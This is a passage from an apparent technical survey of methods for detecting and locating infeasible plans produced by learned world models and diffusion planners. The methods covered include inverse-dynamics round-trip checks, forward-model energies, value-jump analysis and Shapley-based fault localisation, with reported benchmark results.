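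Both tasks are deterministic, so each state and action has one correct outcome. If a task had a hatch that opened at random, the model could predict a possible outcome that was far from the one that occurred, and the test would count this as an error. The test also used predictions along ordinary trajectories. But for plans selected by a long CEM search, Tian and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance was no better than guessing.

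### Restoring and merging the plans of diffusion planners

A diffusion planner already contains a density model, because it learned to turn noise into trajectories like those in the recordings. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2023) uses this model to score whole plans. The method adds noise to a finished plan, has the planner remove it, and measures how far the restored plan is from the original. The average distance over several draws of noise is the *restoration gap*. The gap should be small for a plan made of familiar pieces and larger for a plan that crosses a wall, because the planner should pull that plan towards a different route.

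One experiment tested the gap in a large simulated maze, defining artifacts as plans that pass through walls. These plans tended to have a larger gap than normal ones. The gap was also a better guide to how badly a plan would perform than two older scores that compare a sample with real data in a feature space.

Lee and colleagues prove that a threshold on the gap can keep both false alarms and misses below a chosen rate. They assume that the arrows of the score field are at most *C* long for normal plans and at least *C* + Δ long for artifacts. For a plan described by 100 numbers and error rates of at most 10%, Δ must be at least about 44/σ, where σ is the size of the added noise. The theorem therefore shows only that the gap preserves a separation the network is assumed to make already. Because the same network generates and restores the plan, a network that has wrongly learned that people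 walk through a certain wall will faithfully restore a plan that goes through it.

The gap can also guide the planner. Lee and colleagues trained a second network to predict the gap and used that network's gradient to push plans towards smaller gaps. On robot block-stacking tasks, this raised the average score from 48.8 to 58.2. Adding a regularizer that discourages the second network from basing its prediction on a few isolated steps raised the score to 61.0.

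*Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compares plans with each other instead of with the data. The method samples many plans from the current state and merges them into a tree. Plans share a branch while their states are nearly the same, and each plan adds weight to the branches it uses. The agent takes the first step with the most weight, discards the branches it didn't take, and adds new plans to the rest. In one maze, 5 of 64 sampled plans crossed walls, but the agent didn't follow them because the other plans' branches had more weight. The average block-stacking score rose from 51.4 to 60.2.

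The argument for the tree is the same as for a majority vote. If each plan's next step has a 35% chance of being an artifact, independently of the others, then with 60 plans the tree has less than a 1% chance of following an artifact. But this argument only works if each step's chance of being an artifact is below one half. At 60%, if the faulty plans all share the same next step, the tree will follow them more than nine times in ten. Feng and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a useful planner produces mostly reliable states. In their maze tests, the planner received only a start and a goal and was not conditioned on high reward. Conditioning on reward can make most plans unreliable, as in the earlier two-room example, where about 91% of the sampled plans went through solid wall.

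*Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) presents a later method that corrects plans while the planner is still generating them. At each stage, the method finds the recorded trajectories most similar to the emerging plan, adds a matching amount of noise to them, and finds the main directions in which they vary. It then removes any part of the plan that points in other directions. In the mazes, fewer plans crossed walls with this method than with the restoration gap. The table compares normalized returns.

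| Method | Largest maze | Average of three mazes | Average of nine locomotion tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser alone | 123.0 | 119.5 | 77.5 |
| Restoration gap | 135.4 | 125.3 | 81.2 |
| Restoration gap with regularizer | 143.9 | 128.5 | 81.6 |
| Trajectory aggregation tree | 133.4 | 126.2 | 81.3 |
| Projection onto similar recordings | 151.9 | 136.3 | 82.8 |

The differences in the largest maze are substantial. On locomotion, the four methods' scores differ by less than the 2.2-point gap between two reported scores for the same unaided planner, 75.3 in Lee and colleagues' paper and 77.5 in later papers.

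Lee and Choi blame infeasible plans on inaccurate reward guidance. The network that guides the planner estimates the average return of the plans a noisy plan might become. Exact guidance would exponentiate the returns before averaging them. They prove that the resulting error can grow with the square root of the number of dimensions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Diffuser also produced plans through walls in mazes where it had no reward guidance. Lu and colleagues point out that even the first step of a highly rated plan may be impossible. An agent that replans after each step executes only the first step of each plan, so checking that step matters more than judging the whole plan.

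### Novel plans that would have worked

The main objection to all these scores is that people search for plans partly to find something new. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their method is biased against unseen states.

Results in *ATLAS* give an idea of how much harm this bias could do. For each task, *ATLAS* split 200 problems into a familiar half and a novel half by how far the states on an expert's route were from the training data. Every problem had a route that works. In the TwoRoom task, a planner using the released LeWM model solved 75% of the familiar half and 41% of the novel half. The paper's own method solved 87% and 61%.

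Refusing the more novel half of the TwoRoom problems would avoid 70% of the LeWM planner's failures but also lose 36% of its successes. On PushT, it would avoid 53% of the failures and lose 47% of the successes, which is hardly better than refusing problems at random. These figures are only a rough guide to how a detector would perform, because an agent doesn't have the expert's route when it plans, and some of the failures may come from poor search instead of an artifact.

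A detector can also have a low overall false-alarm rate and still reject the sound plans that matter most. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 sound plans go through the door and 20 go through a real gap that nobody used in the recordings. A detector that flags 5% of the door plans and every gap plan has a false-alarm rate of 6.9%. An experiment would reveal this problem only if it reported false alarms separately for sound plans that are unlike the data.

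A novelty score can narrow the range of a planner's plans. Lee and Choi found that guidance by the restoration gap removed many artifacts but also left the remaining plans with fewer distinct routes. The aggregation tree has a similar bias, since it would discard a real shortcut that appears in only two of 64 plans.

Lee and Choi also looked for rare routes by pushing the planner towards regions with few recordings. There it found workable shortcuts that it had missed before, but it also produced more plans that went through walls. Projecting the plans onto similar recordings removed many of the impossible ones and kept some of the shortcuts. The evidence is a set of pictures from one maze, so it shows that this can work but not how often. The shortcuts must resemble some mixture of recorded trajectories, or the projection would remove them too.

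Transition scores flag new combinations of familiar steps less readily than trajectory scores do, but they still flag a step that nobody has taken. Replacing the veto with a penalty doesn't solve this. The route through the gap behind the cupboard is 7 steps shorter than the route through the door. A novelty penalty worth less than 7 steps lets the agent try the gap if it is real, but also sends the agent into the wall if the gap exists only in the model. A larger penalty keeps the agent from trying the gap in either case.

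## Checking whether a plan agrees with its own predictions

A novelty score flags the walk through the gap behind the cupboard because nobody has walked there before. Another test compares the plan's actions with its predicted states, regardless of how familiar the route is. It uses an inverse dynamics model, a network that takes two consecutive states and infers the action that led from one to the other. If the planned action is two units forward but the network infers one unit forward from the predicted states, either the world model mispredicted the step or the inverse network inferred the wrong action.

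*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) adds this mismatch to the planner's cost. The standard cost depends only on how close the final predicted state is to the goal, so it ignores whether the steps in between could happen. Seo and colleagues report that ACID improved planning across four world models and six tasks, and matched the unmodified planner's accuracy with much less computation. Tian and colleagues build on this idea with what they call a round-trip check, from actions to predicted states and back to actions.

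### The round-trip check step by step

The world models that Tian and colleagues study predict one latent state for every block of five actions, and a plan has five blocks. With the check, each CEM iteration works as follows:

1. The planner samples action sequences as usual, and the world model predicts five latent states for each.
2. For each block, the inverse network takes the latent states before and after it and estimates the sum of its five actions.
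3. The squared difference between the estimated and planned sums, averaged over the blocks, is the plan's residual *r*.
4. The planner adds the weighted residual to the predicted cost *ĉ* and keeps the sequences with the lowest total.

In symbols,

$$r(a)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\lVert g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\big\rVert^2,\qquad \tilde c(a)=\hat c(a)+\lambda\, r(a),\qquad \lambda=\beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}$$

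where *H* is the number of blocks, *g* is the inverse network and *s*(*a*ₜ) is the sum of the planned actions in block *t*. Each σ is a standard deviation over the candidates in that iteration. Their ratio, which comes from ACID, puts the cost and the residual on the same scale, so β alone sets how much the residual counts. Tian and colleagues chose β from four values using about 50 separate problems per task.

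The inverse network is small, with two hidden layers, and learns from pairs of real encoded images in the world model's training data. The world model doesn't change. On Wall, training took 4.5 minutes and the check added 0.2% to planning time. On Cube, training took 15 minutes and the check added 3.1%.

Suppose the model prefers the best artifact to the best sound plan. The check reverses this preference if

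$$\lambda\,\big[r(a^{\text{artifact}})-r(a^{\text{sound}})\big]\;>\;\hat c(a^{\text{sound}})-\hat c(a^{\text{artifact}})$$

For example, suppose the artifact has a predicted cost of 1 and a residual of 0.9, and the sound plan has a predicted cost of 3 and a residual of 0.1. If the standard deviation is 2 for the costs and 0.5 for the residuals, then λ is 4β. With β = 1, the totals are 4.6 for the artifact and 3.4 for the sound plan, so the sound plan is selected. With β = 0.5, they are 2.8 and 3.2, so the artifact is selected.

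The check suits the label fault in the Wall data. In a simplified example, a block of actions that sums to 4 moves the agent 8 units, but the model predicts 4. The inverse network has learned that a move of 4 units takes a sum of 2, so the squared difference between the two sums is 4.

The check would probably miss an agent that walks through a solid wall at normal speed. If one unit of action normally moves the agent one unit, and the model predicts exactly that movement through the wall, the inverse network should recover the planned action. It would also recover the action if the wall had a real gap, so the check doesn't penalize a route for being new, but it can't distinguish a real gap from a solid wall. The check should catch a predicted jump from the wall to the middle of the second room, because no ordinary action would explain it.

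### Why the check compares sums

Suppose an agent moves along a line and each action is the distance it moves. The action blocks (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) end in the same place. The world model predicts only the state at the end of the block, so no network can infer from the predicted states which block the plan used. A network that has to infer single actions can do no better than average the recorded blocks that made this move, and that average might be 0.2 five times.

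The uneven block would then have a squared error of 0.8, even if the prediction is perfect. An artifact with five actions of 0.6 whose predicted states show a total move of only 1 also has a squared error of 0.8, so a penalty on single actions can't distinguish the two plans. Comparing sums gives a squared error of 0 for the uneven block and 4 for the artifact.

For a block of *k* actions, the error always splits into two parts:

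$$\lVert \tilde g-a\rVert^2=\frac{1}{k}\lVert s(\tilde g)-s(a)\rVert^2+\lVert \tilde g^{\perp}-a^{\perp}\rVert^2$$

where *g̃* is the inferred block and ⊥ marks what is left after subtracting the block's mean from each action. The sum determines the first part. The second part depends on how the actions vary within the block, which the two states don't reveal when only the sum affects where the agent ends up. Tian and colleagues drop it because it penalizes sound plans whatever network one uses.

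On TwoRoom, their network predicted the sums with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. A network that predicted single actions had an R² of −0.04, and one with over twenty times the parameters improved on this by at most 0.02. *Bilinear World Models* (2026), whose planner also uses blocks of five, similarly reports that variations within a block had little distinguishable effect on the dynamics it learned.

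A penalty on single actions still helped when the agent executed one plan without replanning. It raised CEM's success rate from 0.39 to 0.64 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.71 on Cube. With replanning, however, it lowered the rate on Wall from 0.88 to 0.76. Without replanning, raising β from 0.5 to 1 worsened the results with single actions on all three tasks, while the results with sums changed by at most 0.04. This comparison uses ACID's target and reported weights with Tian and colleagues' own network, so it tests the choice of target, not all of ACID. If a world model predicts a state after every action, the two methods have the same target.

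Sums are the wrong target for some tasks, such as Reacher, where the actions are torques on an arm's joints and their effects don't simply add up. The states must also be close together in time. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) tested an inverse network on states ten steps apart and found an R² of −4.55 on Cube and −16.8 on PushT. The PushT figure means the network's squared error was almost 18 times that of always guessing the mean. A mismatch found with such a network would mostly reflect the network's own errors.

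### Results on released world models

The table gives the success rate of the final plan without replanning. The rows are in order of adversarial rate, highest first, and the last six planners lose at most 8% of the problems they solve.

| Task | Planner and world model | Planner alone | With the round-trip check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 0.39 | 0.76 |
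| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0.92 | 0.88 |
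| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 1.00 | 0.92 |

All seven planners with a high adversarial rate improved, five of them significantly. MPPI with JEPA-WM gained the most. (The released version of MPPI executes one sampled plan. Executing the mean plan instead would have raised its unaided success rate only to 0.60.)

For CEM on Wall, Tian and colleagues also tried penalizing disagreement among five predictors, with the same normalization. This reached 0.61, significantly below the round-trip check's 0.76. It is a little surprising that the penalty helped at all, since all five predictors learned from the mislabelled recordings. They may have disagreed about the unusually large actions that exploit the fault, but the paper doesn't examine this.

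The check also made the model's predictions a better guide to which candidates to keep. At iteration 20 on Wall, 80% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, compared with 44% without the check.

When the agent could replan, the check raised the success rate on Cube from 70% to 81%. On Wall, it raised the first plan's success rate from 54% to 66%. The final rate there barely changed, from 88% to 89%, because even without the check, a second plan usually succeeded when the first failed.

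The check did not significantly improve any of the six planners with few artifacts, and it made five of them worse. The score for CEM with JEPA-WM on PushT fell from 0.67 to 0.52. On PointMaze, CEM alone solved every problem but failed on 8% of them with the check. Tian and colleagues conclude that it is best not to add the check to such planners.

One possible reason for the losses is that the weight λ divides by the spread of the residuals, so the penalty affects the ranking just as much when the residuals differ only because of small errors in the inverse network. Tian and colleagues don't test this.

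Across fourteen settings, the gain from the check rose with the adversarial rate (rank correlation 0.85). Part of this is unavoidable, since a planner that loses no solved problems has little to recover. Still, the correlation is a reason to measure the adversarial rate before adding the check. The model's validation loss is not a substitute for that measurement. When Tian and colleagues recomputed some normalization statistics in the released TwoRoom model, its validation loss fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10% and the gain from the check rose from 0.04 to 0.09.

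### A similar detector that did no better than guessing

Alrasheed and colleagues also tested an inverse dynamics model as a detector for DINO-WM on Wall, and its AUROC was 0.49, about chance. This seems to conflict with the finding that a check nearly doubled CEM's success rate on the same task with the same world model.

They derive the detector from Bayes' rule. For a current state *z*, an action *a* and a predicted next state *ẑ*′,

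$$p(\hat z'\mid z,a)\;\propto\;p(\hat z'\mid z)\;p(a\mid z,\hat z')$$

The reachability factor, p(ẑ′ | z), is low when no action could lead from the current state to the predicted one. MEND's transition score comes from this factor and had an AUROC of 0.80. The action factor, p(a | z, ẑ′), is low when the predicted state is reachable but only by a different action. If errors in the inferred action are normally distributed, the negative logarithm of the action factor equals the squared residual of an inverse model, up to constants.

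Alrasheed and colleagues attribute the 0.49 to the world model receiving the action as an input. Even its wrong predictions therefore tend to fit the action, as when the agent walks through a wall at normal speed. This explanation is plausible, but they report no separate test of it. They also say the weakness is specific to deterministic environments. Wall is deterministic, though, and the round-trip check works well there, so determinism alone can't explain why the signal is useless.

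Alrasheed and colleagues scored ordinary single-step predictions, whereas Tian and colleagues checked candidates in a search that favours actions whose effects the model gets wrong. They found that the predicted states didn't support the action sums in CEM's final plans on Wall. Ordinary predictions may rarely contain contradictions that large. But the label fault should probably leave some contradiction in them too, so it is unclear why the AUROC wasn't at least slightly above 0.5.

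The detectors were also used for different tasks. An AUROC pools predictions from many situations, while a planner only has to rank candidates for one problem. Suppose there are 100 problems, each with one sound plan and one artifact, and the artifact always has a slightly higher residual. If residuals vary much more between problems than within them, the pooled AUROC is only 0.505, even though ranking by residual is correct within every problem. The planner also reranks its candidates in all 30 iterations, so the effect of even a weak preference for sound plans can accumulate.

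Poor classification is normal for plans that a search has selected. Tian and colleagues tried to separate CEM's failing plans from its successful ones on Wall and Cube using predicted cost, several novelty scores and the size of the planned actions, and got AUROCs from 0.46 to 0.63. They don't report an AUROC for their own residual, which would be the natural figure to compare with 0.49.

A third possibility is that the detector from Alrasheed and colleagues had to infer something that the states don't determine. This is less likely, because they report that it reconstructed actions accurately.

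Tian and colleagues tested sums against single actions and showed that the penalty improves plans, but the explanations based on searched plans and on ranking are still conjecture. One could test them by applying the same inverse network to ordinary predictions and to CEM's candidates, then computing the AUROC across all problems and within each problem.

### Checking diffusion plans with a forward model

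Replaying a CEM plan in its own world model reproduces the predicted states. A diffusion planner generates states without rolling out a forward model, so a forward model can be used to check them. Lu and colleagues do this in SAGE (self-supervised action gating with energies).

Their planner generates 50 sequences of states, and an inverse network supplies the actions. A separate predictor, trained on the recordings, then takes each planned state and action and predicts the next latent state. The plan's "energy" is the average distance between these predictions and the planned states:

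$$E=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert f(z_k,a_k)-z_{k+1}\big\rVert_1$$

where *f* is the predictor, *z*ₖ is the latent state for planned state *k*, and *K* is 10, out of a plan of 32 steps. SAGE discards the fifth of the plans with the highest energy. From the rest, it picks the plan with the highest *J* − 0.1*E*, where *J* is the critic's score.

This direction can catch a plan that the round-trip check would miss. If a plan moves the agent through a solid wall, the inverse network might infer an ordinary step forward. Given that action, a predictor trained well enough to know that agents stop at walls would leave the agent on the near side, while the plan puts it on the far side.

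Lu and colleagues first tested the energy by shuffling the actions in a short stretch of recorded trajectories. It ranked the shuffled steps as more suspicious than the rest, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99 depending on the type of task. In a related test with actions swapped between transitions, SAGE had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.88 for simpler predictors that worked directly on the states. These cases are easy because a shuffled action has nothing to do with the state that follows it. An artifact that survives a planner's selection may contain a much subtler contradiction. Alrasheed and colleagues avoided using artificial corruptions as their main measure because their detector learns from such examples. SAGE's training also includes a term that penalizes the predictor if it does well with swapped actions, although Lu and colleagues say this term matters only at the very start.

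A maze test with 500 candidates addresses high-scoring artifacts more directly. The critic alone could select trajectories that crossed walls or left the maze, while SAGE suppressed these and kept a variety of routes. The paper shows this result in a figure but doesn't give a count.

The benchmark results are stronger evidence that SAGE improves control. Over 18 tasks with 500 episodes each, it raised the average normalized score from 95.6 to 97.7, a gain with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.8 points. It also added 6.8% to the planner's running time. In one of the two kitchen tasks, the score rose from 90.0 to 96.6. The 1.5-point gain on the mazes was not significant, and Lu and colleagues attribute this to scores in the two smaller mazes already being near the ceiling.

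SAGE's performance could fall when it checked 20 or more steps, because the predictor's errors accumulate. Discarding too many plans removed some of the most valuable ones. A heavy energy penalty favoured plans that were easy to predict over plans that would earn more reward.

### World action models

Some world action models generate the actions and future images jointly, and others predict the images first and infer the actions from them. In the second kind, rerunning the network that inferred the actions would return the planned actions, so the check needs a separate network. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) trains an inverse model on demonstrations with the robot being controlled and uses it to infer the robot's motion from the imagined future. The method then compares this motion with the generated action, scoring continuous movement and gripper commands separately.

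*Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the predicted future with what the robot observes after carrying out the actions. The paper calls this action-state consistency, which sounds similar to checking a plan against its own predictions, but it can only be measured after the plan has run. The measure predicted whether an episode succeeded with an AUROC of 0.77 for one model and 0.88 for another. These figures come only from tasks where successful episodes were more consistent on average than failed ones, so they overstate how well the measure would work across all tasks.

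Before execution, the method uses a consensus among predictions instead. The model generates eight candidate futures, and the robot follows the one closest to their average. This raised the success rate from 66.6% to 67.3% on 24 kitchen tasks and from 90.2% to 93.0% on about 50 two-armed tasks. Both gains could be due to chance, since there were only 50 trials per kitchen task and 10 per two-armed task. Even trying all eight candidates in the simulator and keeping the most consistent one reached only 68.0% on the kitchen tasks. As with the trajectory aggregation tree, most of the candidates may share an error.

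On some tasks, failed episodes were more consistent than successful ones. Ruan and colleagues attribute this to "background collapse", in which the robot stalls, the model predicts a nearly static scene, and the prediction is accurate because nothing moves. Across all episodes, consistency tended to fall as the scene changed more, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.35 for the two models.

The round-trip check can have the same problem. A plan to stand still, with a prediction that nothing moves, has almost no residual, so its only substantial penalty is for distance from the goal. If β is too large, the planner may rank this plan above a sound one whose actions are harder to recover from its predictions.

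## Finding the faulty step: where the predicted return jumps

The round-trip check gives each block of a plan its own residual, but a large residual doesn't always affect the plan's score. A plan can contain a dozen slightly wrong predictions and score highly because of just one. To find that one, an agent can track the predicted return through the plan and look for the step where it rises.

### The jump at each step

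Following the return requires a value function *V*, which estimates the return still to come from a given state. If step *t* of a plan leads from predicted state *ŝ*ₜ to *ŝ*ₜ₊₁ with predicted reward *r̂*ₜ, the jump at that step is

$$\delta_t=\hat r_t+\gamma V(\hat s_{t+1})-V(\hat s_t)$$

where γ is the discount factor. The jump is zero when the step brings exactly what *V* already included. Many learning algorithms use the same quantity, usually called the temporal-difference error, to decide which actions to reinforce. One of them is PPO, on which Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, build a method for dividing credit among an agent's actions.

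For a plan of *H* steps, the discounted jumps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\delta_t=\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\hat r_t+\gamma^H V(\hat s_H)\Big]-V(\hat s_0)$$

The value of each intermediate state appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. The bracketed term is the plan's predicted return, including the value of its final state. So if a plan's predicted return is much higher than the value of its starting state, the excess must appear as jumps at one or more steps.

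In a made-up variant of the two rooms, the agent earns 2 points for a coin in the first room and 45 for a chest in the second. The agent seldom reaches the chest before time runs out because the door is far away, so *V* is only 10 at the start. With no discounting, the estimated total is the reward so far plus the value of the current state.

| Step | Predicted reward | Value of the next state | Estimated total | Jump |
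|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10 | 10 | – |
| 1. Walk | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2. Walk | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3. Take the coin | 2 | 9 | 11 | +1 |
| 4. Walk through the wall | 0 | 46 | 48 | +37 |
| 5. Open the chest | 45 | 0 | 47 | −1 |

Over the five steps, the estimated total goes 10, 10, 11, 48, 47. The jumps add up to 37, the difference between the final 47 and the starting 10, and nearly all of the change happens at the step through the wall. The biggest reward comes one step later, but by then *V* already includes the chest, so opening it doesn't raise the total. Someone who looked only for the largest predicted reward would have checked the wrong step.

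Filos and colleagues measure uncertainty as the spread between estimated totals of this kind. The six totals here have a standard deviation of about 18, which marks the plan as odd but doesn't show which step is responsible. When Filos and colleagues left one state of a gridworld out of the training data, the disagreement also spread to the surrounding states as the model predicted further ahead. Unlike the standard deviation, the jumps depend on the order of the totals.

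### Why a jump is only a suspect

The predicted return also jumps when an opportunity is real. In the original two rooms, the jumps on the route through the gap behind the cupboard add up to 7, the number of steps the route would save, whether or not the gap exists. The predicted return has to jump somewhere in any plan that beats what the agent would usually expect, so a detector that rejected all large jumps would reject most large improvements.

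Luck also produces jumps. Li, Lee and Bareinboim describe a task with a branch that gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does last. The value before the last step is 0.5, so a sample that receives 1 jumps by 0.5 at that step, even though the action had no effect and the model may be perfect. Over many samples, the jumps average zero. It makes sense to replay each plan and discard those that were merely lucky before looking for jumps.

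The error may be in the value function, *V*. If *V* overrates an unfamiliar state in the middle of a plan, the estimated total rises when the agent enters the state and falls again when it leaves, so the final total is unaffected. An overrated state at the end of the plan is worse because no later step corrects the total.

A faulty step can also produce no jump. If *V* gave the best return possible *in the world model*, it would already include the walk through the wall, and no step of a deterministic plan could have a positive jump. Training the value function on the model's own predictions brings *V* closer to this case, so the test works best with a value function learned from real experience.

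The jump can also come later than the fault. Suppose the chest is behind a locked door, and at step 2 the model wrongly predicts that the agent picks up a key that is out of its reach. If hardly anyone in the recordings carried a key, *V* may give the key no value, so the estimated total stays flat until the door opens at step 4, where the model correctly predicts that a key opens the door. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game of Pong with a similar delay. The screen goes black for the agent at step 536, but the lost point doesn't show until step 600.

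### Running the suspect step in a trusted simulator

To check the jump, one can reset a trusted simulator to the predicted state just before it, run the planned action, and compare the result with the prediction. For the chest plan, this means placing the agent at the wall and running step 4. If the agent stays on the near side, step 4 is the faulty step, provided the simulator models that wall correctly.

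Even if the simulator's result matches the prediction in the one-step test, an earlier step may be faulty. After a reset to a state in which the agent holds the key, the door will open in the simulator even if the plan's earlier steps never get the key. So one also needs to run those steps from the real starting state and check that the simulator reaches the state the model predicted. If the agent reaches the door without the key, an earlier step is faulty, and one can repeat the one-step test further back.

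Simulating a single step takes less computation than running the whole plan, keeps the simulator's own errors from accumulating, and ties any disagreement to one transition. However, resetting the simulator to the start of that step can be difficult, because it needs a full description of the scene, including velocities, and a latent state may not contain all of it. Li and colleagues use functions that save and restore the exact state of an Atari game, but these can restore only states that the game has already visited. A state that exists only in the world model has no saved copy, so someone has to construct it.

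### Splitting the return error over the steps

Jumps measure surprise relative to *V*. It is more useful to measure how much each transition contributes to the difference between the predicted and executed returns, and this difference can be split exactly among the transitions.

Let *W*ⱼ be the total reward if the world model supplies the first *j* transitions of the plan and the real environment carries out the remaining actions from there. Then *W*₀ is the executed return, *W*_H is the predicted return, and

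$$W_H-W_0=\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\big(W_{j+1}-W_j\big)$$

Neighbouring terms differ in only one transition, which comes from the model in one term and the environment in the other. In the chest plan, counting only rewards earned within the five steps, *W*₀ to *W*₃ are all 2, and *W*₄ and *W*₅ are 47, so the whole error of 45 comes from step 4. The jump there was only 37, mainly because *V* includes the 9 points an agent at the wall usually earns, whereas the rest of this plan earns nothing once the wall stops the agent.

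*Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) uses such hybrid runs to prove a general result about policies. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapt it for an agent that learns only from recordings. Their "telescoping lemma" is

$$\eta_{\hat M}(\pi)-\eta_M(\pi)=\gamma\,\bar{\mathbb E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat T(s,a)}V(s')-\mathbb E_{s'\sim T(s,a)}V(s')\Big]$$

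The left side is the predicted return of the policy π minus its true return. On the right, *T̂* is the learned dynamics, *T* the real dynamics, and *V* the true value function of the policy. The outer expectation is a discounted sum over the states and actions that the policy visits *in the model*. At each step, the bracket compares the true value of the model's next state with that of the real next state. The lemma assumes that the model's reward function is correct. If it isn't, one has to add the reward error at each step.

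A wrong prediction that doesn't change the value contributes nothing. A method for locating faults should ignore such errors, but Yu and colleagues point out that the true value function is unknown, so they replace the bracket with an upper bound. If no reward exceeds *r*_max in size, the bracket is at most *r*_max/(1−γ) times the total variation distance between the two predictions. MOPO then subtracts an estimate of the model's error from the reward at every step, so that the policy avoids regions where this estimate is high unless the gain is worth the risk.

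The bound is useful for caution but much less so for finding the faulty step. Suppose *r*_max is 1 and γ is 0.9. A model that is certain of the wrong floor colour gets a bound of 10, and so does a model that is certain the agent can walk through a wall. (The lemma is still in use. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) restates it in work on taking patients off heart support.)

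*MoMA* (2024) gives the identity with the roles of model and environment swapped, so the sum runs over states visited in the real environment and the value function is the model's. This version is much more convenient after a failed execution because nobody has to place a simulator in an imagined state. The agent can restart the model from each observation it recorded in the real run, let the model predict the rest of the plan, and see where the predicted total drops sharply. But the plan has to run first, either in the environment or in a simulator of it.

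### Bisection

For a plan of 60 steps, computing every *W*ⱼ takes 59 hybrid runs in addition to the predicted and executed returns. If a single step is at fault, about six hybrid runs are enough to find it.

One way to find the faulty step in a 60-step plan is to have the model predict the first 30 steps and the simulator run the last 30. If the total return is close to the predicted return, the fault is in the first half, and if it is close to the executed return, the fault is in the second half. Each further check halves the remaining stretch, so six checks in total are enough for a plan of up to 64 steps.

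This method requires a simulator that can start from a predicted state, unless one uses the swapped version with a recorded run. It also requires reliable comparisons. If chance events make each check wrong 5% of the time, all six are right only about 74% of the time, so in a stochastic task it is better to average several runs at each check or reuse the same random draws.

For bisection to identify a faulty step, one transition must also account for most of the gap between the predicted and executed returns. Bisection can always find a step where the total crosses the midpoint of that gap, but if the error builds up evenly over 60 steps, that step contributes only a sixtieth of it.

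Finally, bisection requires that errors don't cancel. Suppose the model wrongly adds 45 points at step 10, subtracts them at step 25, and adds 45 again at step 50. At step 30, the predicted total equals the executed return, so the search moves to the second half and misses the faults at steps 10 and 25. If all the errors push the return the same way, one can correct the step that bisection finds and search again, which takes about six checks per fault.

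### Faults that act together

Suppose a plan passes through two locked doors, at steps 20 and 40, and the model wrongly predicts that both open. The agent earns 1 point if it gets through both. If the model predicts the first part of the plan and the simulator runs the rest, the return rises from 0 to 1 only when the model's part includes step 40, so the whole error is attributed to step 40. If the simulator runs the first part instead, the return falls to 0 as soon as that part includes step 20, and the whole error is attributed to step 20. The two orders give different answers even though both calculations are exact.

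The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, resolves this by averaging over every possible order of switching the steps, one at a time, from the real transition to the model's. A step's Shapley value is the average change in return when that step switches, and the values always add up to the full gap between the real and predicted returns. With two doors, the return rises by one point only when the second door switches. Each door is second in half of the orders, so each gets a credit of 0.5.

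*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the same idea to find why language-model agents fail, because checking one step at a time misses faults that cause damage only in combination. It also warns that re-running one step with fresh randomness resamples every random step after it, so a different outcome may not be due to the suspected step.

The number of combinations doubles with every added step, so computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for long plans. Li and colleagues therefore divide the run into two halves, compute the credit of each, discard any half with almost no credit, and divide what remains. For a Pong game of about 1,750 steps, it takes 11 rounds to get down to single steps. They prove that the search finds every responsible step with high probability if there are few such steps, the steps all push the return in the same direction, and grouping steps into blocks changes their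 combined credit only a little. The amount of computation still grows steeply with the number of faults, and ten responsible steps would require about a thousand combinations in a round.

In the experiments, an ordinary simulator serves as the world model and a disturbed copy as reality. In the full Pong game, blackouts reduced the agent's score from 21 to 15, but only two of them, at steps 536 and 1,311, caused the drop. In a 1,000-step run of the platform game CoinRun, wind spoiled ten jumps, and repairing two of them restored the whole return. The search needed 28 simulated runs for a Pong game of 100 steps and 156 for 3,000 steps. A version without the halving needed an average of 750 runs for 100 steps and 4,200 for 300. Bisection would need only seven checks for 100 steps, but it follows one fault at a time and can't divide the blame among several.

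In Pong, the 100% success rate of Li and colleagues' method partly follows from how they chose *K*. They counted a method as successful if removing its top *K* blackouts restored the score, and they took *K* from their own method's ranking. Their test in a small gridworld is cleaner because they planted one, two or five penalties themselves. The search found all of them in runs of up to a million steps.

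None of these experiments used a learned world model, which Li and colleagues leave for future work. Their theory assumes that all but the few responsible steps contribute exactly nothing. In a learned model, almost every transition is slightly wrong, so more blocks would probably keep some credit and the search would take more computation.

### Which steps decide the return in Atari games

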